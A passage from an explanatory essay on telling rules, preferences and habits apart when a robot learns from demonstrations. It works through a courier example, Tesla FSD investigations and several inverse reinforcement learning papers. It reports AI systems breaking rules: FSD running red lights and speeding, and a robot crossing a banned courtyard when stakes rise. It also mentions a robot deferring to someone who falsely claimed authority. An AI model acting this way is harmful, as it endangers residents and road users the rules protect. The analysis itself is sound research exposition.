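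Some of the cars stopped completely at a red light and then drove into the junction. Sina's article on the investigation, *288万辆特斯拉被调查* (2026), reports that investigators took this as a sign that the fault might be in the system's decisions rather than its cameras. The document that opened the investigation doesn't draw that conclusion, and it also mentions complaints that FSD failed to detect or display the correct state of the light. A car could stop correctly and then mistake another lane's green light for its own.

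Several incidents happened at one junction in Joppa, Maryland, where Tesla has since taken action. A fault that recurs in one place is more likely to come from the layout of the lights or lanes, or from the map, than from a habit drivers have everywhere. Copying human drivers is also an unlikely explanation for running red lights in general, since most drivers stop at them.

For every crash, NHTSA asks Tesla what the system perceived, whether the perception was accurate, and what response the system planned. The answers could narrow the possibilities, because classifying a red light as green is a different mistake from classifying it as red and planning to go. But even a clear case of the second mistake wouldn't show that the system had learned the behaviour from people.

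Sina reports that on 2 September 2026 the investigation was still a preliminary evaluation, the first stage of the process, and that NHTSA had not ordered a recall. Electrek lists it separately from NHTSA's inquiry into how FSD performs in poor visibility, which the agency upgraded to an engineering analysis, a more advanced stage, in March 2026.

Speeding is a more plausible case of copied human driving, because so many drivers do it. According to a Belgian road-safety group cited in *Tesla Full Self-Driving repeatedly exceeded speed limits, attempted prohibited cyclist passes* (Sinkewicz, 2026), FSD broke the limit in most of the 30 km/h zones the group tested around Brussels. The finding doesn't show why the car sped. It might have copied local drivers, but it might also have missed the signs, used an outdated map or followed a speed setting that someone had chosen.

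Two other cases show how hard it can be to tell what caused an incident. A Tesla ran a stop sign in New Jersey and killed an 82-year-old man. *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man* (Lambert, 2026) reports that the company's own data confirm that driver assistance was on, but it is unclear from the record whether this was FSD or the older Autopilot. In October 2026, NHTSA also began reviewing a petition, *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (NHTSA, 2026), which alleges that Tesla's driverless taxis speed past schools. The petitioner supplied links to three videos, and the agency has not yet decided whether to investigate.

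### Which mistake costs more?

Suppose two robots take over from the courier. The first works where crossing the courtyard is forbidden, but it has learned the ban as a dislike worth 5 points, and it chooses according to the maximum entropy model. The second works where crossing is allowed, but it has learned the courier's habit as a ban.

| Gain from crossing, in points | Chance that the first robot breaks the ban | Points the second robot loses per trip |
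|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8% | 1 |
| 3 | 12% | 3 |
| 5 | 50% | 5 |
| 7 | 88% | 7 |

Both mistakes become more serious as the stakes rise. A rule learned as a preference is hard to detect in advance, because the robot would probably make a month of ordinary trips without crossing, as would a courier who only disliked crossing. The owner might then trust the robot with an urgent delivery, and it would probably cross. Making the robot choose less randomly would remove the occasional crossings on ordinary days but make a crossing on the urgent day almost certain.

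The second robot never does anything that looks wrong. If the detour takes a minute and the robot makes one trip on each of 250 working days, it wastes about four hours a year, and nobody is likely to complain. A regulator that relies on complaints would also miss this kind of error, because people report a car that runs a red light, but few would report one that takes a needlessly long route.

The two mistakes also harm different people. The detours delay the owner's deliveries, while the crossings harm the residents whom the ban protects. An owner who judges the robot by its delivery times would notice the detours, if anything, and might even be pleased that the crossings cause no delays, without knowing that the robot was breaking a rule.

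Learning a false prohibition isn't always safer than missing a real one. A car that has learned never to cross a solid line may stay behind a fallen tree and block an ambulance. A car that has learned to stay still once it stops may sit at a green light while traffic comes up behind it, though mistakes like these at least attract attention.

A habit learned as a rule is difficult to correct from experience. When the first robot crosses, someone may shout, and it can raise its estimate of the penalty. The second robot never crosses, so it gets no such correction.

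## What further evidence separates the three, and what should a learner do in doubt?

An accurate statement of why people avoid the courtyard would separate prohibition, preference and habit, but most other evidence separates only one of them from the rest. For example, offering a bonus for crossing the courtyard can reveal a preference, and taking down the sign can reveal a prohibition. A robot that has to act before it has such evidence should usually ask, if asking takes little effort, a violation would have serious consequences and the answer is reliable.

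| Further evidence | What it can separate | What it may leave open |
|---|---|---|
| A bonus for crossing | Preference from the other two, if the courier takes the bonus | Prohibition or habit, if the courier ignores it |
| The same job on a different map | Preference from habit | A rule that applies on every map |
| A rule change the courier knows about | Prohibition from the other two | Preference or habit, if the courier still goes round |
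| A closure that breaks the routine | Habit from a lasting dislike, if the courier keeps the new route | Whether the old route was a habit or a mistake |
| A correction from a bystander | Someone else's objection from the courier's own taste or habit | Whether a rule lies behind the objection |
| A direct question | All three, if the answer is accurate | All three, if it isn't |
| A reason recorded with the demonstration | All three, if the reason is true | All three, if it isn't |

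### Changing the reward, then the rule

Suppose the depot pays a bonus worth 5 points for each crossing. A courier who dislikes the cobbles by 3.9 points used to cross on 5 per cent of trips and now crosses on 89 per cent. A courier under a ban still never crosses. Two detours in a row now favour a ban over this dislike by 84 to one. Without the bonus, reaching the same odds would take about 83 detours in a row.

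A larger bonus isn't always more informative. The table compares a courier who dislikes the cobbles by 2 points with one who dislikes them by 6, using the earlier values of 10 for crossing and 9 for going round.

| Bonus, in points | Mild dislike: chance of crossing | Strong dislike: chance of crossing | Evidence per trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27% | 0.7% | 0.77 |
| 3 | 88% | 12% | 1.52 |
| 10 | Over 99.9% | 99.3% | 0.006 |

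The last column is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how easily an observer can tell two patterns of behaviour apart:

D(P₁ ‖ P₂) = Σ P₁(τ) log(P₁(τ) / P₂(τ))

P₁ and P₂ are the probabilities that the two couriers take route τ. With a bonus of 10, both couriers nearly always cross, so a trip reveals almost nothing. In *Active Inference via Incentive Design*, Wei, Shi and colleagues (2025) choose payments that make this divergence large while keeping their cost down. Everyone receives the same public offer, so the observer doesn't need to know in advance which person is which. In simulated grids, inference was more accurate with the payments than without them. The people in their model differ in what they want, how they discount the future or how reliably their moves work, so a designer would have to add a courier who obeys a ban and one who acts from habit.

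Paying real couriers to cross can make a prohibition or a habit look like a dislike. A courier who is offered money may conclude that crossing is now allowed, and an announcement about routes may make a courier with a habit think about the route for the first time in years. Either courier would then take the bonus, as someone with a dislike would.

Changing the rule first is therefore safer. The owner of the courtyard takes down the sign and tells the courier, and the depot offers the bonus a few weeks later. By then the courier has permission to cross, so the bonus can't be mistaken for permission. A courier who responds to neither change has a habit or a very strong dislike, and smooth paving, as in the devaluation test, would help to separate the two.

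A second gate where the sign stays up provides a comparison. If crossings rise to 40 per cent of trips where the sign came down and to 10 per cent where it stayed up, perhaps because roadworks have slowed the street, removing the sign accounts for only about 30 points of the rise. Closing the street for a few days is a weaker test because, as in the London strike, people who keep the new route afterwards may have broken a habit or discovered that the route is better.

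### The same person on another map

Watching someone work on a second map can settle questions that a longer record from the first map can't. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out which rewards fit a complete record from one environment, assuming the maximum entropy model. There is one for every way of assigning a value v(s) to each state:

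r(s, a) = β log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)]

As before, β sets how noisy the person's choices are. The value v(s) is everything the person expects from state s onwards, and E[v(s′)] is its average over the states the action may lead to. The record fixes the first term, but the learner can choose v freely. For example, 18 states with five actions each give 90 rewards to find. The record supplies only 72 independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state add up to 1. The other 18 numbers are the values v(s), one for each state.

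Rewards are hard to infer from choices because each choice combines an action's immediate reward with the later rewards it leads to. A second demonstrator with the same reward function but a different discount factor or map combines them differently. The altered reward from earlier adds 3 points to everything the courier does at the gate and subtracts 2.7 from every step that leads there. These changes cancel for a courier whose rewards lose a tenth of their weight with each step. If a second courier's rewards lose a fifth instead, the 3 points are worth only 2.4 one step earlier, so the altered reward makes routes through the gate 0.3 points worse. If this less patient courier doesn't avoid the gate to that extent, the learner can discard the altered reward.

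Cao and colleagues call two environments value-distinguishing if the equation

w(s) − γ₁ E₁[w(s′)] = z(s) − γ₂ E₂[z(s′)]

can hold for every state and action only when w or z is the same number everywhere. The subscripts refer to the two environments, and w and z are candidate errors in the values of the states. If the condition holds, the two records together fix the reward up to a constant, or else no single reward fits both.

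Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a check that a computer can run before anyone records a demonstration. The unknowns are the value of each state to each of the two demonstrators, so 18 states give 36 unknowns. One always stays free, because adding the same number to every reward changes nothing. The check passes if the two maps supply 35 independent equations, which they did in all 100 randomly generated cases. A 100-square grid also passed when moves went astray 40 per cent of the time in one version and 20 per cent in the other. It passed again when only the discount factor differed, which works if the available actions lead to sufficiently different places.

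Some rewards stay unknown however many demonstrators the learner watches. If rain gives every action 5 extra points, the bonus never shows in the courier's behaviour, because the courier can't make it rain and has no reason to act differently when it does. Rolland and colleagues prove this for rewards that depend on anything that changes by itself, such as weather or share prices. Not knowing the exact reward is often harmless. In their grid with changing winds, four demonstrators were enough to predict the best behaviour under new winds, even though more than one reward still fit the demonstrations.

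These results also assume that the learner knows how each person discounts the future. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) describes a toy problem with two demonstrators whose discount factors the learner doesn't know. It reports that every guess at the two factors came with a reward that fitted the demonstrations perfectly, but about 40 per cent of those rewards did badly on new tasks.

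### A rule that applies on every map

Cao and colleagues' formula requires every action to have a nonzero probability, and an absolute ban breaks that requirement. If nobody ever crosses a courtyard on any map, π(cross | at the gate) is zero everywhere and its logarithm is undefined, so the learner has to drop crossing from its equations. The remaining equations may still determine the reward for every other action, but they don't include the reward for crossing, which could be −50, 2 or 200. The reward for anything people can reach only through the courtyard is also left undetermined. With unlimited data, the maximum entropy model would still show that a ban exists, but not what the couriers would do if somebody lifted it.

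A rule that works like a fixed charge is harder to notice. If crossing is worth 2 points to couriers and every town fines them the equivalent of 0.9 for it, the learner will infer a value of 1.1 from every town's records. This answer is unique, but it is the couriers' preference minus the fine, and data from more towns with the same fine won't separate the two.

A change in circumstances can reveal a ration. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour showed that a ration acts like a penalty whose size depends on the circumstances. Suppose a new door on the far side of the courtyard makes crossing lead to 1 more point. A courier who is allowed to cross on three mornings in four still crosses on 75 per cent of mornings. The learner would infer from the crossings before the change that crossing itself is worth 1.10 points more than going round, but from those after it that the difference is only 0.10. No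 single reward fits both, so the learner has reason to suspect a rule. It should also suspect a habit, because a courier who hasn't adjusted to the new door would leave the same record.

The most useful second environment for the courier's robot is therefore a town with cobbles but no sign. Extra maps with the same sign can improve the learner's other estimates, but not its estimate of what causes the detour.

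### Choosing the next demonstration

A learner that can choose what to watch next can pick cases where its explanations predict different behaviour. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to choose environments. The program first collects demonstrations in each available environment in turn. Once its estimate of the reward is good enough, it picks the environment where behaviour is most sensitive to the parts of the reward that are still most uncertain. The learned reward worked as well in other environments as the rival methods' rewards did, and needed up to five times fewer demonstrations. But the program can't learn about rewards that have no effect on behaviour in any available environment, which would include the reward for crossing if the ban applied in all of them.

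Qiu, Chiu and Chou (2025), in *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations*, choose start and goal points instead, in order to map a forbidden region. Their program represents the region with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives both an estimate and an uncertainty at every point. Each round has four steps:

1. The program finds places where a demonstrated path pressed against something hidden, and fits the model to them.
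2. It draws several boundaries that are consistent with the data so far.
3. On each boundary, it finds the point where the model is least certain.
4. It picks a start and a goal that are probably safe, placed so that the shortest permitted path between them should touch the boundary near that point.

The demonstrator then travels between the two points without having to enter the forbidden region, and the program adds the path to its data. The program prepares one pair of points in case the boundary bulges outwards there and another in case it curves inwards.

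The researchers compared this with choosing start and goal points at random, and counted how many test points each method misclassified as safe or unsafe.

| Simulated task | Test points | Errors, chosen demonstrations | Errors, random demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unicycle, first region | 2,500 | 1 | 53 |
| Unicycle, second region | 2,500 | 0 | 22 |
| Unicycle, third region | 2,500 | 11 | 127 |
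| Quadcopter | 27,000 | About 220 | About 1,560 |

The gap looks smaller in percentages, at 99.96 against 97.88 per cent for the first region, because most test points are far from any boundary and easy to classify. Qiu and colleagues also report better results on a seven-joint robot arm, in simulation and on the real machine, but give no accuracy figure for it.

Like most constraint inference methods, the program takes the demonstrator's goal as given, here a short, smooth path. It would therefore mark cobbles as forbidden even if the courier merely dislikes them. A designer could still use the idea to compare causes. Suppose half of the courtyard is paved, and the depot gives the courier an errand whose shortest path crosses only that half. A courier who takes that path is probably avoiding cobbles, while one who still goes round is more likely to be avoiding the courtyard.

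### What people say about their reasons

A correction shows that someone objects to an action, so it matters who gives it. If the courier tells the robot not to cross, the reason could be any of the three. If the porter says it, the reason can't be the courier's own taste or habit. Permission is more informative, because "you can go through there" from the porter rules out a ban.

A direct question can separate all three causes, but people may misreport their own habits. They may also present a taste as a rule, because "We're not supposed to" is a more respectable answer than "I don't like it". Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that crossing is forbidden. Couriers report a real ban 95 per cent of the time, but 20 per cent of those who are free to cross also say it's forbidden. A courier's answer of "forbidden" then raises the chance of a ban to only 35 per cent. The same answer would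 raise it to 91 per cent if it came from a porter who wrongly reports a ban just 1 per cent of the time.

The wording of the question also matters. The robot can check the answer to "Who would object if I crossed?" with someone else, whereas "Why do you go round?" prompts the courier to come up with a reason. A habit is harder to ask about because the courier may never have thought about it, but it may help to ask when the courier last tried the other route.

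A depot could also have couriers note the reason while recording, when the sign or the rattling trolley is in front of them. The note should include who made the rule, so somebody can confirm it. A wrong reason may be worse than none, since training on a stated reason can change what a language model learns whether or not the reason is true.

### Cross, go round or ask?

Suppose crossing gains the robot 2 points, breaking a rule costs 50, and asking costs 0.5. If p is the probability that crossing is forbidden, and the robot crosses after asking only if the answer is that it may, the three choices are worth

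cross = 2 − 50p

go round = 0

ask = 2(1 − p) − 0.5

| Chance that crossing is forbidden | Cross | Go round | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.75 | 0 | 1.49 |
| 10% | −3 | 0 | 1.3 |
| 50% | −23 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 80% | −38 | 0 | −0.1 |

Asking is the best choice when the chance of a ban is between roughly 1 and 75 per cent. Below that range a violation is too unlikely to justify the question, and above it the answer will probably be no. If one answer serves for a whole year of 250 trips, the range widens to between about 0.004 and 99.9 per cent.

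Unreliable answers make asking less valuable. When the chance of a ban is 10 per cent, the courier's error rates given above reduce the value of asking from 1.3 to 0.7. Missing a real ban is the worse mistake. If couriers missed more than about 27 per cent of real bans, following their answers would be worse than going round, even if they never invented a rule. When a courier says that crossing is forbidden, the chance that it really is forbidden is 35 per cent. Asking is still worthwhile at that level of doubt, so the robot should check with the porter.

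If the robot has no good estimate of p, it can use Lazzati and Metelli's rule and pick the option with the smallest worst-case loss compared with the best choice in hindsight. Crossing could lose 48 points and going round could lose 2, but asking a reliable person never loses more than 0.5. If nobody is available to ask, the rule has the robot cross on 4 per cent of trips, which is hard to defend to the residents.

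The calculation assumes that crossing is worth 2 whenever it's allowed. That is reasonable if the courier avoided the cobbles out of habit, but crossing may gain the robot less if the courier avoided them because they damage parcels.

It also puts a finite price on breaking a rule, so a valuable enough parcel would outweigh even a confirmed ban.

### Which rules should stay open to learning?

*Alignment by Socialization* proposes that the decision should depend on how sure the designer is of the rule and how much harm a violation would do. If the designer can be sure that people never want the action, the designer should build a ban into the agent. If not, the agent should learn from people's reactions, starting from an assumption as strong as the designer's confidence in the rule. If the designer is unsure and a single violation would end the project, no design can guarantee that the project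 survives.

The argument rests on a model in which many copies of an agent face the same choice between completing a task and observing a rule, such as whether to share a document or withhold it. People then reward one of the two actions, and only the copies that took it produce successors. The table covers 139 encounters with one situation. In the first two columns of figures, people never want the task completed in that situation, and in the last column they want it completed 5 per cent of the time.

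| Agent | Average violations | Chance that 100 copies never violate the rule | Chance that 100 copies survive if the rule has exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learner with no strong assumption | 4.5 | Below 0.01% | 92% |
| Learner that starts as if it had seen 10,000 refusals rewarded | 0.014 | 25% | 0.1% |
| Learner that starts 99% sure of a ban and drops it at the first exception | 0.010 | 37% | 4% |
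| Built-in ban | 0 | 100% | 0.1% |

The case for a built-in ban is strongest when later training might weaken what an agent has learned. If the learner in the first row sees people reward good conduct 100 times and then goes through training that rewards only finished tasks, it will more likely than not commit a violation within 12 encounters. The same training wouldn't affect a built-in ban. Learning also depends on the people who give the rewards. If they care only about fast deliveries, the robot will learn to cross.

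The case against a ban is that a designer who relies on demonstrations could easily mistake a courier's habit for a rule. But the last column probably exaggerates this danger, because copies in the model that refuse a task people wanted leave no successors, whereas the courier's robot would lose only 2 points. In an appendix that relaxes this assumption, copies that wrongly refuse leave half as many successors as usual, and those that break the rule leave none. Always refusing is then best as long as people want the task completed no more than half the time. So a learner could follow the rule strictly while the evidence supports it, and abandon it if the evidence changes.

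The model also assumes that the agent can recognise each situation and see which action people wanted. It leaves out asking, which the paper lists as a limitation. Asking would make the choice less stark. The courier's robot could go round by default, ask the porter, and adopt a fixed ban only if the porter confirms one. The robot's own experience would never weaken that ban, but the courtyard's owner could lift it. The courier's robot would then need a way to check who was speaking, because the robot that learned who owned which block gave way to someone who only claimed to be the owner.
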